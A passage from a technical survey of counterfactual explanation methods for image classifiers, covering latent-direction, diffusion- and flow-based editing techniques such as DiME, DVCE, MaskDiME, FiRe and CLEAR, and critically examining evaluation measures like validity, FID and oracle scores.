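Attributes found by StylEx apply to many images, while most counterfactual explanations concern only one. Sobieski and Biecek showed in 2024 that a single direction in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder can also change the label of almost every image in a dataset. They find the direction $d$ from one source image, using the small network that imitates the classifier score. For any other image with code $z$, they then generate an image from

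$$z' = z + \alpha d$$

and choose only the step length $\alpha$ separately, by trying a range of values.

For smiling and age on CelebA and CelebA-HQ, one direction per task changed the label for 96.0% to 97.5% of the images. For five labels on CheXpert chest X-rays, the share ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity.

A direction that works across images does not necessarily change a single attribute. The age direction changed the skin and mouth area of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, and Sobieski and Biecek found it difficult to name an attribute that it changed in every face. Directions from five different source images worked about equally well (96.4% on average) but altered faces in visibly different ways. A fairly flat decision boundary in latent space could explain this, because many directions would cross it if followed far enough.

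To get several explanations per image, one method computes mutually perpendicular directions along which the imitated loss has the greatest curvature. The three best directions for smiling on CelebA-HQ changed the label for 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of the test images. Each altered the cheeks and mouth differently, so they are more like variations on a smile than separate attributes.

Sobieski and Biecek also propose a heat map to show which of the visible changes mattered. The method moves an image towards its counterfactual in small steps. For each pixel, it divides the change in score at every step by the change in that pixel, averages the results and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In their example, the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose and gives little weight to changes to a hair clip and the eyes.

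Because all the pixels change at the same time, the formula can give high values to pixels that don't affect the score. Suppose the score falls from 0.9 to 0 while a tooth and a hair clip both darken in equal steps. The formula gives each of their pixels a value of 0.9, even if the classifier ignores hair clips. The map can distinguish pixels only by when and how unevenly they change, so it cannot replace a test that changes them separately.

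### Directions in a foundation model

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, from January 2026, makes that separate test fast. The method, DiDAE, uses a frozen foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP, as its encoder, and trains only a diffusion decoder that turns the encoder's codes back into images. It divides the code into directions at right angles to each other. If the training images have attribute labels, it rotates the directions to match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, it uses the directions in which the codes vary most.

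DiDAE can reverse one direction without using a classifier, which shows what the foundation model encodes. To explain a particular classifier, it uses the one-step formula described earlier, with a linear model that imitates the classifier. The formula produces one counterfactual image per direction, even for directions that hardly matter, so the size of the step is part of the explanation. If the linear model's output is 1 and a unit step along a direction changes it by 0.5, the formula takes a step of 4 units. If a unit step changes it by only 0.01, the formula takes a step of 200 units, probably far beyond any realistic code.

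The researchers measured how often the new image changed the labels given by both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it. For linear classifiers of hair colour built on CLIP codes, DiDAE succeeded in 49.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% to 11.5% for three gradient-based methods. For an ordinary image classifier, DiDAE succeeded in 42.0% of cases and SCE, the explainer that Bender and colleagues proposed in 2025, in 92.0%. The paper's statement that SCE "slightly outperforms" DiDAE understates this gap. DiDAE is faster, at about 12 faces per second compared with 0.02 for SCE.

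Separating directions by geometry does not always isolate single attributes. In a test without labels on pictures of a small square on a plain background, DiDAE found directions for the brightness of the square and of the background, but mixed horizontal and vertical position. Two diagonal directions are as perpendicular as a horizontal and a vertical one, and nothing in the data favours the pair that people would name.

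### What a coordinate contains

Unless labels fix the meaning of a coordinate, people have to name it after looking at examples. This is easy for glasses and much harder for medical images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied StylEx to classifiers that predicted characteristics such as sex, race and high blood pressure from eye photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. A panel of technical, medical and social experts then discussed each attribute. According to the paper, the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed.

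People name a latent coordinate after the change they notice, but the coordinate may also change other attributes. In a test on handwritten digits, de Mijolla and colleagues found that one coordinate changed both the thickness of the strokes and the size of the holes. Their classifier detected holes, so some of the credit for its output could wrongly go to stroke thickness. They concluded that an explanation is only as good as the representation it is based on.

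Labels don't fully solve this problem either. When Oueslati and colleagues changed only the "male" concept of a woman's face, C-VCE kept her long hair but removed her make-up, because "male" and make-up are strongly correlated in CelebA. A viewer who saw the score change couldn't tell whether the classifier had responded to the make-up or to the rest of the face. If two attributes always occur together in the training images, a generator can reproduce all of them using a single coordinate for both attributes.

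## Editing natural images with diffusion and flow models

Researchers tested most GAN and autoencoder explainers on digits, faces and medical scans. The images in each collection share one layout, so a fairly small generator can learn to produce them. Everyday photographs vary far more. ImageNet, the standard collection, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including snakes, volcanoes and carbonara, and the objects vary in size and background.

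Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues pointed out in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) that StylEx had worked on datasets with a few similar classes, such as bird species, whereas ImageNet's classes need different sets of attributes. Training a new StyleGAN2 for every classifier would also be impractical at this scale. In *CounterFlow* (2026), Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues describe a similar limit for C3LT, another GAN explainer, which needs a separate set of networks for each pair of classes.

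According to Oueslati and colleagues, diffusion models became the standard because they train more stably than GANs and produce sharper images than autoencoders. A diffusion model can also learn from images alone, whereas ExplainGAN and progressive exaggeration build the classifier into the generator's training. The classifier is used only when the diffusion model generates an image, so one diffusion model can help explain any number of classifiers.

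### Guided denoising

Mixing the query image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ gives a noisy image at level $t$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.64, for example, $z_t$ is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. A diffusion model uses $z_t$ to predict a mean $\mu(z_t)$ and a variance $\Sigma(z_t)$ for the slightly cleaner image $z_{t-1}$, draws an image from that distribution, and repeats these steps until no noise remains.

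An explainer steers this process towards the target class:

1. Add noise to the query image, up to some intermediate level.
2. Compute the gradient of a loss $L$ that is low when the classifier score for the target class is high and the image stays close to the query image.
3. Shift the mean against this gradient and draw the next image: $z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$.
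4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image is clean.

The gradient pushes the image across the decision boundary, and the denoising keeps it looking like a photograph. The process starts from the query image with some noise added, so it preserves the coarse layout.

The starting noise level has a large effect on the edits. *CLEAR* reports that when its edits started from 20% noise, they changed a smile classifier's label for 86.4% of faces. With 40% noise, they changed the label for 99.6% of faces and altered 1.3 other attributes on average. With 60% noise, these figures rose to 99.9% and 3.3.

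### Why the classifier's gradient fails on noisy images

The original form of guidance, from 2021, used a classifier trained on noisy images. This doesn't help to explain an existing classifier, because retraining it on noisy images would produce a different classifier. Most classifiers are trained only on clean photographs, so their gradients on a half-noisy picture provide little information about the features they normally use.

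In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) generated counterfactual images for ImageNet photographs in two ways, giving the classifier either an estimate of the clean image at each step or the noisy image itself. With the noisy image, validity fell from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 35% for Swin, two accurate modern classifiers. It didn't fall for two classifiers trained on noisy images.

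An explainer must therefore give the classifier a clean image at every step. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain that image and how they use the resulting gradient.

### Denoising completely at every step

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, the first explainer to use a diffusion model. At each step, DiME fully denoises a copy of the noisy image without guidance and gives the result, $x_t$, to the classifier.

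The exact gradient would have to travel back through every one of these denoising steps, which takes too much memory. DiME uses a shortcut instead. If the noise $\varepsilon$ in the mixing formula stays fixed, changing the clean image by some amount changes the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times that amount, so

$$\nabla_{z_t} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\, \nabla_{x_t} L$$

This treats denoising as the exact reverse of adding noise, which is true only approximately.

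DiME is slow. It divides the process into 200 levels and starts at level 60, so it needs 60 guided steps, plus 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770 unguided steps to produce the clean copies. In total, it runs the denoising network 1,830 times. If the label doesn't change, DiME gives the classifier's loss more weight and starts again, up to two more times. Doubling the number of levels would roughly quadruple the number of runs.

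DiME produced much more realistic faces than earlier methods. For the smiling attribute on CelebA, its FID was 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE and 35.8 for progressive exaggeration. DiME starts with the photograph, while the other two methods must rebuild the face from a compressed code, which probably explains part of the gain.

Diffusion alone did not make natural images easy to edit, however. DiME changed the smiling label of 97.2% of the CelebA faces, but *MaskDiME* cites later tests in which DiME changed no labels for three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as sorrel (a chestnut horse) and zebra.

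### Estimating the clean image in one step

FastDiME, from 2024, avoids the inner loop. A diffusion network in effect predicts the noise in an image, and subtracting this prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ gives an immediate estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The cost now grows in proportion to the number of steps, and Sevellec and colleagues put the speed-up over DiME at about 20 times.

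The estimate is poor when there is a lot of noise. Many clean images fit the same noisy one, and the estimate is roughly their average, so it looks blurred. Errors in the predicted noise also affect the estimate more when there is more noise. If the predicted noise is off by 0.1 at some pixel, the estimate is off by 0.075 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.64, but by 0.49 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.04.

*MaskDiME* shows the effect by putting one-step estimates into DiME without its other changes. Validity for smiling fell from 97.2% to 55.2%, and the FID rose from 3.17 to 95.8. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised validity to 100%, but left visible artefacts and an FID of 15.9. FastDiME itself, which also restricts where the image may change, reached 99.0% validity with an FID of 4.18, but only 14% validity in the sorrel and zebra test.

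### Filtering an adversarial attack

ACE, a 2023 method from the same researchers as DiME, starts with an adversarial attack on the classifier, but adds noise to the image and denoises it with a diffusion model before the classifier receives it. This mostly removes faint adversarial patterns, so the attack succeeds only through changes that the diffusion model retains. The gradient also passes back through the denoising steps, which filters out much of the gradient's noise.

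ACE then compares the result with the query image and marks the pixels that changed most. The diffusion model repaints the marked region to blend in with the rest of the photograph, which stays unchanged.

This worked on ImageNet, though unevenly. ACE's two versions, which measure distance from the query image differently, changed the label for 47% and 81% of the images in the sorrel and zebra test, and for 85% and 97% in a test with two breeds of cat. ACE needs about ten times as much memory as MaskDiME. MaskDiME's developers also criticise ACE for fixing the region beforehand, because a new expression can move the outline of the mouth and cheeks while the region stays in place.

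### A second classifier as a guide

Augustin and colleagues also used one-step estimates of the clean image in their method, DVCE, but found that these did not prevent results close to adversarial examples. When they guided the diffusion model with Swin alone, a photograph of a ladybird hardly changed, yet its Swin score for "weevil" was 0.99. Averaging the gradient over several altered copies of the image did not solve the problem.

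DVCE adds a second classifier trained to withstand adversarial changes, because the gradient of such a robust classifier tends to follow features that people can see. It combines the two classifiers' gradients so that the robust classifier's gradient guides the change to the image, but the change still raises the score of the classifier under study.

Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows $w$. Otherwise it follows the direction closest to $w$ within a cone of 30° around $v$:

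$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sin 30^\circ\, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. A small step along $u$ raises the score because $u$ is only 30° from $v$. The printed formula also multiplies $u$ by its overlap with $w$, which reverses the direction if the gradients are more than 120° apart. The paper's claim that the step always raises the score is false in this case, though such large angles should be rare.

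DVCE starts halfway through the diffusion process and scales the classifier and distance terms so that the same settings work for every image. This let Augustin and colleagues explain several leading ImageNet classifiers without adjusting the method for each one, which they say no earlier method had done.

### Whose features does DVCE show?

In an image of some 200,000 pixel values, two unrelated gradients are almost at right angles. DVCE's step will therefore often lie on the edge of the cone, with 0.87 of its length along the gradient of the classifier under study and 0.5 along a direction from the robust classifier. The first part is larger, but it produced hardly any visible change when used alone, so much of what a viewer sees may come from the robust classifier.

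Väth and colleagues tested this with a network that had random weights and so had learned nothing about any class. The network never assigned a generated image to the target class, but five trained classifiers did so for 14% to 23% of the images. Without the robust classifier, these figures fell to 4% or less. The recognisable features had therefore come from the robust classifier, not from the network that the images were supposed to explain.

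Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any image that the classifier under study doesn't assign to the target class. That would remove every image made for the random network, but few of those made for a trained one. With the robust guide, ConvNeXt assigned 95% of the images made for it to the target class, and Swin recognised that class in 54%. Without the guide, these figures fell to 83% and 20%. Most of the features that another classifier can recognise thus depend on the guide.

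Väth and colleagues interpret the low agreement between classifiers as a sign that most of them rely on features that aren't essential to the class. This may be right, but the search may also have found adversarial directions that don't affect how the classifiers label ordinary photographs.

The same doubt applies to DVCE's comparison of classifiers. Augustin and colleagues turned a photograph of a mosque into a stupa and a church for each of three classifiers, and concluded that all three seem to treat the roof and towers as the most prominent feature. But the same robust classifier helped guide all three sets of images, so the shared emphasis on the roof and towers may come from that classifier. In their user study, 20 people found meaningful changes in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods. That study explained the robust classifier itself, which needed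 no second classifier to guide the images, so its results cannot show that DVCE explains ordinary classifiers well.

### Restricting where the image may change

Most recent methods limit the region that the guidance can alter, as ExplainGAN did with its mask. *MaskDiME*, from February 2026, takes the region from the classifier's gradient and updates it at every step. The method needs no training of its own and uses DiME's diffusion model with one-step estimates. At each step it:

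1. finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, 5% of the image for smiling and 10% for most other tasks
2. denoises those pixels with guidance, and replaces the others with a noisy version of the query image
3. estimates the clean image, and keeps the estimate only in a smaller region, usually half as large, with the query image's own pixels everywhere else.

The second, smaller region keeps the classifier's gradient strong for longer by giving the classifier a less altered image. The gradient weakens as the image approaches the target class, and the terms that keep the image close to the query then start to dominate.

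On CelebA, MaskDiME changed every label for smiling and age, with FIDs below 0.8. On the three pairs of ImageNet classes, it changed 99.7% to 100% of the labels. It ran over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME. However, the paper acknowledges that FID is better when most pixels are unchanged, so some of the improvement in FID comes directly from the mask.

A mask preserves the background, the hair and the person's identity, which makes the change easy to see. As with ExplainGAN, it can also hide part of the classifier's behaviour. If a smile classifier responds strongly to the mouth and more weakly to long hair, MaskDiME will use its 5% of the pixels on the mouth and leave the hair unchanged. The method's developers add that the gradient is noisy on datasets with many classes, so the mask may also be in the wrong place.

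### Refining at one noise level

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) object in *FiRe* to changing the noise level. At high noise, guidance can make large changes but can't confine them, and at low noise the image is too rigid for the change the classifier requires. FiRe therefore stays at one level, a mixture of 60% photograph and 40% noise, and improves the noisy image in up to 15 updates. For each update, a separately trained network predicts the clean image in a single step, more accurately than FastDiME estimates it.

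FiRe also keeps a record of the regions it has already edited, so a partial change is kept when the mask moves. It stops editing when the score for the target class reaches 0.85. In a test on smiling faces from CelebA-HQ, disabling this stopping rule raised the FID from 1.98 to 3.47 but left validity at 99.9%, so the additional updates changed the images without changing more labels.

Zeng and colleagues got better results by keeping the noise level fixed. Before they added masks, 15 updates at a fixed level switched 95.2% of the labels with an FID of 19.1, compared with 90.3% and 31.5 for 15 updates at changing levels.

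FiRe took 6.37 minutes to produce 1,000 counterfactual images of CelebA faces, about a third of MaskDiME's time. But FiRe's clean-image network has to be trained for each dataset, which took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors for CelebA, while MaskDiME can use an existing diffusion model. FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 images, so it makes up for its training time only after roughly 96,000 images. It is the better choice for a large audit or for a dataset where the network is already trained.

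### Flow models and guidance that conflicts with them

Flow models replace the random steps of diffusion with continuous paths. *LeapFactual*, from October 2025, follows such paths between noise and images in the latent space of an autoencoder. Its flow also takes a class as input and learns from the labels the classifier gives to the training images.

To turn an 8 into a 6, LeapFactual first follows the path backwards from the image's code towards noise, with "8" as the class. This removes the information about the class and ideally leaves only the rest, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. It then follows the path forwards with "6" as the class. One leap may not be enough, so the method repeats it, and the number of repeats depends on the dataset.

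LeapFactual needs the classifier's labels but not its gradients, so noisy or vanishing gradients can't affect it. It also deliberately goes past the classifier's decision boundary. The paper argues that a search that stops at the boundary may return a misleading "6" that lacks the features of a real 6. This is right for someone who wants new training data, but someone who wants to know what the classifier does may learn more from the unconvincing 6, because it shows that the classifier's criteria for a 6 differ from ours. An image well inside the class looks better but gives less information about where the boundary lies.

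CounterFlow, introduced by Sevellec and colleagues in October 2026, edits images without passing through noise or using an autoencoder. It pairs each training image with a similar image from the target class and learns a velocity that leads from the first to the second. Editing a new image then takes only a single pass along the learned path. Training also uses a loss based on the classifier's output, so it requires access to the classifier's gradients. The paper's examples are digits and small CIFAR10 photographs, which are much simpler than ImageNet images.

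*CLEAR*, also from October 2026, keeps the guidance but uses the flow to correct it. At every step, the flow has a velocity $v$ towards a natural image, and the classifier pulls in a direction $r$ towards the target class. If the two partly oppose each other, CLEAR splits $r$ into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

$$\hat{r} = r_\perp + (1-\beta)\, r_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{-\cos(r, v)}{0.5}\Big)$$

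For example, let $v$ point along $(1, 0)$ and let $r$ be $(-0.3, 0.95)$. The cosine is −0.3, so $\beta$ is 0.6, and CLEAR keeps 40% of the opposing part. The corrected pull is $(-0.12, 0.95)$. If the two directions don't conflict, $r$ stays as it is.

For the smiling attribute on CelebA-HQ, CLEAR achieved 99.6% validity and an FID of 2.18. Keeping all of the classifier's guidance gave 99.7% validity and an FID of 4.47, while completely removing the opposing part gave 95.6% and 3.66. CLEAR's correction was mild, keeping 83% to 89% of the opposing part on average.

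Even so, the correction favours images that are likely under the generator. If a classifier responds to an unusual feature, the flow will tend to oppose that feature, and CLEAR will weaken it. This makes the images more realistic, but it could suppress the unusual features a developer is looking for.

CLEAR edits only a region chosen from a Grad-CAM heat map for the target class and keeps the query image's own pixels elsewhere, as ExplainGAN's composite does. The paper rightly notes that keeping those pixels unchanged doesn't show that the region separates relevant from irrelevant content. Any mistake in the heat map also carries over into the explanation. When 3% of the pixels were editable instead of 5%, validity for smiling fell to 88.0%, so some of these faces needed changes in a wider area.

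FiRe and CLEAR also keep only the largest connected patch of the pixels they select, so the final image can differ from the query image only within that patch. Neither paper discusses this restriction. If an age classifier responds to wrinkles beside both eyes, the final image may change them beside only one eye, unless the patch stretches across the face.

### Editing without gradients

TiME, from 2024, uses a text-to-image model, a diffusion model that generates images from written prompts. It needs only the predicted labels from the classifier. TiME groups images by the class the classifier assigned them and learns an artificial word for each group, which the text-to-image model can use like any other word. To explain how a photograph was classified, TiME converts the photograph to noise and then denoises it with the target class's word in the prompt.

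This works for classifiers behind an online interface, but it does not directly test which changes affect the classifier's score. The classifier influences the edit only through how it sorted the images, so the learned word describes everything that the images in a group have in common. If most of the faces that a classifier labels "old" wear glasses, the word may add glasses even if the classifier ignores them.

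TiME also preserves less of the photograph. In the age task on CelebA-HQ, it changed 89.9% of the labels, and a face recognition network matched only 79.3% of its images to the original person, compared with 95.0% for DiME. On BDD100K street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should go forward or slow down, TiME changed 81.8% of the labels and ACE changed 99.9%. TiME's FID was 51.5, far worse than ACE's 1.02. LeapFactual also works without gradients, but it must train a flow on each classifier's labels.

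### Comparing the methods

The table gives validity in percent. The smile figures are for CelebA-HQ, and the last validity column is for sorrels and zebras in ImageNet. A dash means that the comparisons in *MaskDiME*, *FiRe* and *CLEAR* contain no figure for that task.

| Method | Year | Access | Second classifier | Datasets | Validity, smile | Validity, sorrel–zebra | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
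| DiME | 2022 | Gradients | No | CelebA | 97.0 | 0.0† | Baseline |
| DVCE | 2022 | Gradients | Robust classifier | ImageNet | – | 57.8† | – |
| ACE | 2023 | Gradients | No | Faces, street scenes, ImageNet | 95.0 | 47.0–81.0 | Slower than MaskDiME |
| FastDiME | 2024 | Gradients | No | CelebA, chest X-rays | 99.0* | 14.0† | About 20× DiME |
| TiME | 2024 | Labels | No | CelebA-HQ, street scenes | 97.1 | – | – |
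| LeapFactual | 2025 | Labels | No | Benchmark and astronomical images | – | – | – |
| MaskDiME | 2026 | Gradients | No | Faces, street scenes, ImageNet | 99.4 | 99.7 | Over 30× DiME |
| FiRe | 2026 | Gradients | No | Faces, chest X-rays | 99.9 | – | About 3× MaskDiME |
| CLEAR | 2026 | Gradients | No | CelebA-HQ, ImageNet | 99.6 | 99.9 | 58× DiME, 2.5× MaskDiME |

\* This figure is from CelebA, with smaller images and a different classifier, so it is not comparable with the rest of the column.
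† This figure is from tests by the developers of RCSB, a competing method, so it is not strictly comparable with figures that developers report for their own methods.

The speed comparisons use different graphics processors and image sizes, so their ratios can't be multiplied together. CLEAR's two ratios imply that MaskDiME is about 23 times faster than DiME, but in MaskDiME's own test the figure was more than 30 times. There is no direct test of FiRe against CLEAR, though their FIDs for smiling on CelebA-HQ are similar, at 1.98 and 2.18.

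The newest methods don't lead on every measure. RCSB, a 2025 method that fixes the editable region in advance, changed 94.7% of the labels in the sorrel and zebra test, fewer than MaskDiME or CLEAR. But it had a better (lower) FID, at 8.0 compared with 32.5 for MaskDiME and 24.3 for CLEAR.

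## How counterfactual images are scored

Researchers usually compare explainers by averaging a few measures over many images. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) tries to balance validity, closeness to the query image, sparsity and realism. Väth and colleagues list diversity instead of sparsity. An explainer can score well on most of these measures with images that explain nothing, although each measure captures something a good explanation should have.

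### Validity

For $N$ query images and a target class $y_t$, validity is the share of finished images that the classifier assigns to that class:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x') = y_t\big]$$

where $F$ is the predicted class and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Published validity figures do not always follow this formula. A catalogue of explanation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes targeted counterfactuals, which must reach a chosen class, from untargeted ones, which only have to leave the original class. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes the targeted version, but its printed formula counts any change of class. The two definitions give the same result when there are only two classes, but can differ when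 there are more. If an explainer tries to turn 100 handwritten 9s into 4s, and 60 become 4s, 25 become 7s and 15 remain 9s, validity is 60% by the targeted definition and 85% by the untargeted one.

Leaving failed searches out of the total causes a similar problem by raising measured validity. Researchers also often compute the other measures on valid images only, as Hvilshøj and colleagues did. An explainer that succeeds only on easy images may then seem to make small, realistic changes because its failures are excluded.

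Most explainers directly raise the classifier's score for the target class, so high validity mainly shows that the search works. Validity is a minimum requirement for an explanation.

### Closeness

The simplest measures of closeness add up the differences between pixel values:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_1 = \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|, \qquad \lVert x - x' \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

LPIPS passes the original image and the counterfactual through a pretrained network and compares the network's responses to corresponding patches. For faces, researchers also report the face verification rate.

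All of these favour adversarial examples. Take a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, with 49,152 values between 0 and 1. Suppose an adversarial example shifts every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, while a real counterfactual image redraws a mouth of 800 pixels, changing each of its 2,400 values by 0.2. Suppose also that both images switch the label to "smiling":

| | Adversarial example | Redrawn mouth |
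|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Yes |
| Summed difference ($L_1$) | 193 | 480 |
| Euclidean distance ($L_2$) | 0.87 | 9.8 |
| What a viewer sees | No change | A smile |

An adversarial example can be just as valid as a generated counterfactual image and much closer to the original, and a face recognition network would almost certainly match it to the same person. It therefore scores better as an explanation on validity, closeness and identity preservation, even though a viewer can't see what changed.

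Väth and colleagues recommend LPIPS over pixel distances because it corresponds better to human perception, but their results show that it can also be misleading. The images they made for a network with random weights had the best average LPIPS, 0.26, although none was valid. The images they made for a robust classifier had the worst, 0.38, although other trained classifiers assigned them to the target class far more often than the rest of the images.

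Face verification can also give a low score to a correct counterfactual image when the classifier is confounded. If a smile classifier responds to a person's apparent sex, an image that correctly reveals this may no longer look like the same person.

### Realism

The usual measure of realism is FID. To compute it, one passes the real and the generated images through a pretrained network, usually Inception V3, and records the features it extracts. If the two sets of features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

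$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) reduces to the squared difference between the means of the real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the feature averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1 in generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

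FID gives misleadingly good scores to explainers that keep most of the original pixels. When FID compares the generated images with the query images themselves, an explainer that returns every photograph unchanged scores exactly 0, because the means and covariances in the formula are the same for both sets. An explainer that alters 5% of the pixels and copies the rest scores close to 0, even if the altered patch looks wrong. Comparing the generated images with other real photographs would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because the copied pixels still come from a real photograph.

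FID also does not measure whether each generated image matches its query image, so a generator that produced convincing faces of unrelated people would score well. Its values depend on the network and the number of features. Väth and colleagues used 64 features and obtained average FIDs of 0.8 to 3.2, while Hvilshøj and colleagues used 256 features from a small classifier and obtained 98 to 484 on faces. These ranges do not show whose images were more realistic.

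IM1 and IM2 measure realism with autoencoders, on the principle that an autoencoder rebuilds an image well if it resembles the training images. Let $A_q$ be an autoencoder trained on the target class, $A_p$ one trained on the original class, and $A$ one trained on all classes. Then

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - A_q(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' - A_p(x') \rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\lVert A_q(x') - A(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' \rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

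where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values are better for both. IM1 is low if the image looks more like the target class than the original class, and IM2 is low if the autoencoder for the target class and the general one rebuild the image in the same way.

Hvilshøj and colleagues found cases where IM1 and IM2 fail. When they turned a handwritten 1 into a 7 and into a 0, the two results looked about equally realistic, but the 7's IM1 score was twice as good. An almost black picture got a better IM2 score than a legible 8, presumably because a picture with little in it is easy to rebuild. On faces from CelebA-HQ, three very different explainers had almost the same IM1 score, between 0.98 and 1.03.

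Scores also depend on the scale of the pixel values. For one set of digits, IM2 (multiplied by 100) was 0.55 with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, and 2.46 with values from 0 to 1. Comparing scores from papers that use different scales can therefore rank methods in the wrong order.

### Sparsity and diversity

For images, sparsity usually means changing few attributes rather than few pixels. Rodríguez and colleagues measured it as the average change in facial attributes, and a common version is the mean number of attributes changed. An oracle classifier predicts a list of attributes, such as the 40 labels in CelebA, before and after the edit, and the count is the number that differ. If adding a smile also changes "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", the count is 3.

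A low count of changed attributes is meant to indicate a simple explanation. But the oracle cannot detect a change that has no label, such as a new background, and it counts one visible change several times when labels are correlated. An explainer also scores worse for revealing that a confounded classifier responds to several attributes. An adversarial example usually changes none of the attributes the oracle detects, and so gets the best possible score.

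The Label Variation Score, proposed by Hvilshøj and colleagues, keeps more of this information. It uses a separate oracle for each label and averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between that oracle's predictions before and after the edit. If the probability of "lipstick" rises from 10% to 90%, the divergence is 0.37, out of a possible 0.69. This gives one number per label, so a person can judge which changes are acceptable. For example, an edit that targets "wearing make-up" would be expected to add lipstick but not a smile.

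Diversity applies to explainers that return several counterfactual images for one query image. Väth and colleagues suggest averaging LPIPS over all pairs in the set. They did not compute this average because running their diffusion methods repeatedly would have taken too long. A high average shows only that the images differ. Five faces with the same smile but different backgrounds would score well and still give only one reason for the label.

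Bender and colleagues report that their explainer, SCE, produces far more diverse explanations than ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Only SCE has a component for producing different explanations, so the result reflects what each method is designed to do more than how well it does it.

### Checking with a second classifier

An adversarial example can score well on validity, closeness, FID and sparsity all at once, so several researchers add a second classifier to the evaluation. They reason that faint adversarial patterns mostly affect the network they were made for, while a visible change should alter the predictions of other networks too. The oracle score of Hvilshøj and colleagues is the share of images to which the original classifier and the second one, called the oracle, assign the same class.

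The score was tested on three methods for generating counterfactual images: a gradient search on the pixels, as in the original proposal by Wachter and colleagues; a search guided by an autoencoder and class prototypes (typical codes for each class); and an invertible network that both classifies and generates images. On CelebA-HQ, the label to change was "wearing make-up".

| Method | MNIST distance | MNIST FID | MNIST oracle score | CelebA-HQ validity | CelebA-HQ distance | CelebA-HQ FID | CelebA-HQ oracle score |
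|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 16 | 50 | 73% | 96% | 147 | 206 | 83% |
| Prototype search | 43 | 308 | 38% | 81% | 344 | 484 | 33% |
| Invertible network | 99 | 91 | 93% | 99% | 684 | 98 | 90% |

Distance here is the sum of $L_1$ and $L_2$. The pixel search makes by far the smallest changes on both datasets. It also has the best FID on MNIST, although its digits are hard to recognise as members of the target class. On faces, the invertible network has the best FID, and a viewer would also rank it first. The invertible network has the best oracle score on both datasets, but part of its lead may come from the classifier, since its counterfactuals explain its own classifications while the other two methods explain those of an ordinary network.

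The oracle score is less reliable than this ranking makes it look. The pixel search still scored 83% on faces, although the researchers describe its changes as similar to adversarial ones. When they rescaled the pixel values of the same MNIST images and trained new models for that scale, the pixel search's oracle score fell from 73% to 48%.

Väth and colleagues object that the oracle score also counts agreement on the wrong class. If the classifier and the oracle both still classify an image as a cheetah when it was meant to show a leopard, the score counts this failure as a success. Väth and colleagues prefer to measure how often an oracle predicts the target class, and to use several oracles because any one of them can be wrong.

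The oracle score can penalize a correct explanation. Suppose a smile classifier relies on lipstick, and an explainer reveals this by adding lipstick and nothing else. The classifier now labels the image "smiling" and a good oracle labels it "not smiling", so the score counts the image as a failure. Under the test that Rodríguez and colleagues used for DiVE, the same disagreement counts as a non-trivial success, but an adversarial example would also pass. A separate oracle for lipstick would distinguish the two images, because its output would change only for the one with lipstick.

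### A benchmark with known attributes

That remedy needs labels for everything that might change, which photographs of faces don't have. In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2023), Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues object that CelebA's labels do not fully describe its images and that some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. They also argue that existing measures do not reflect how useful an explanation is to its users.

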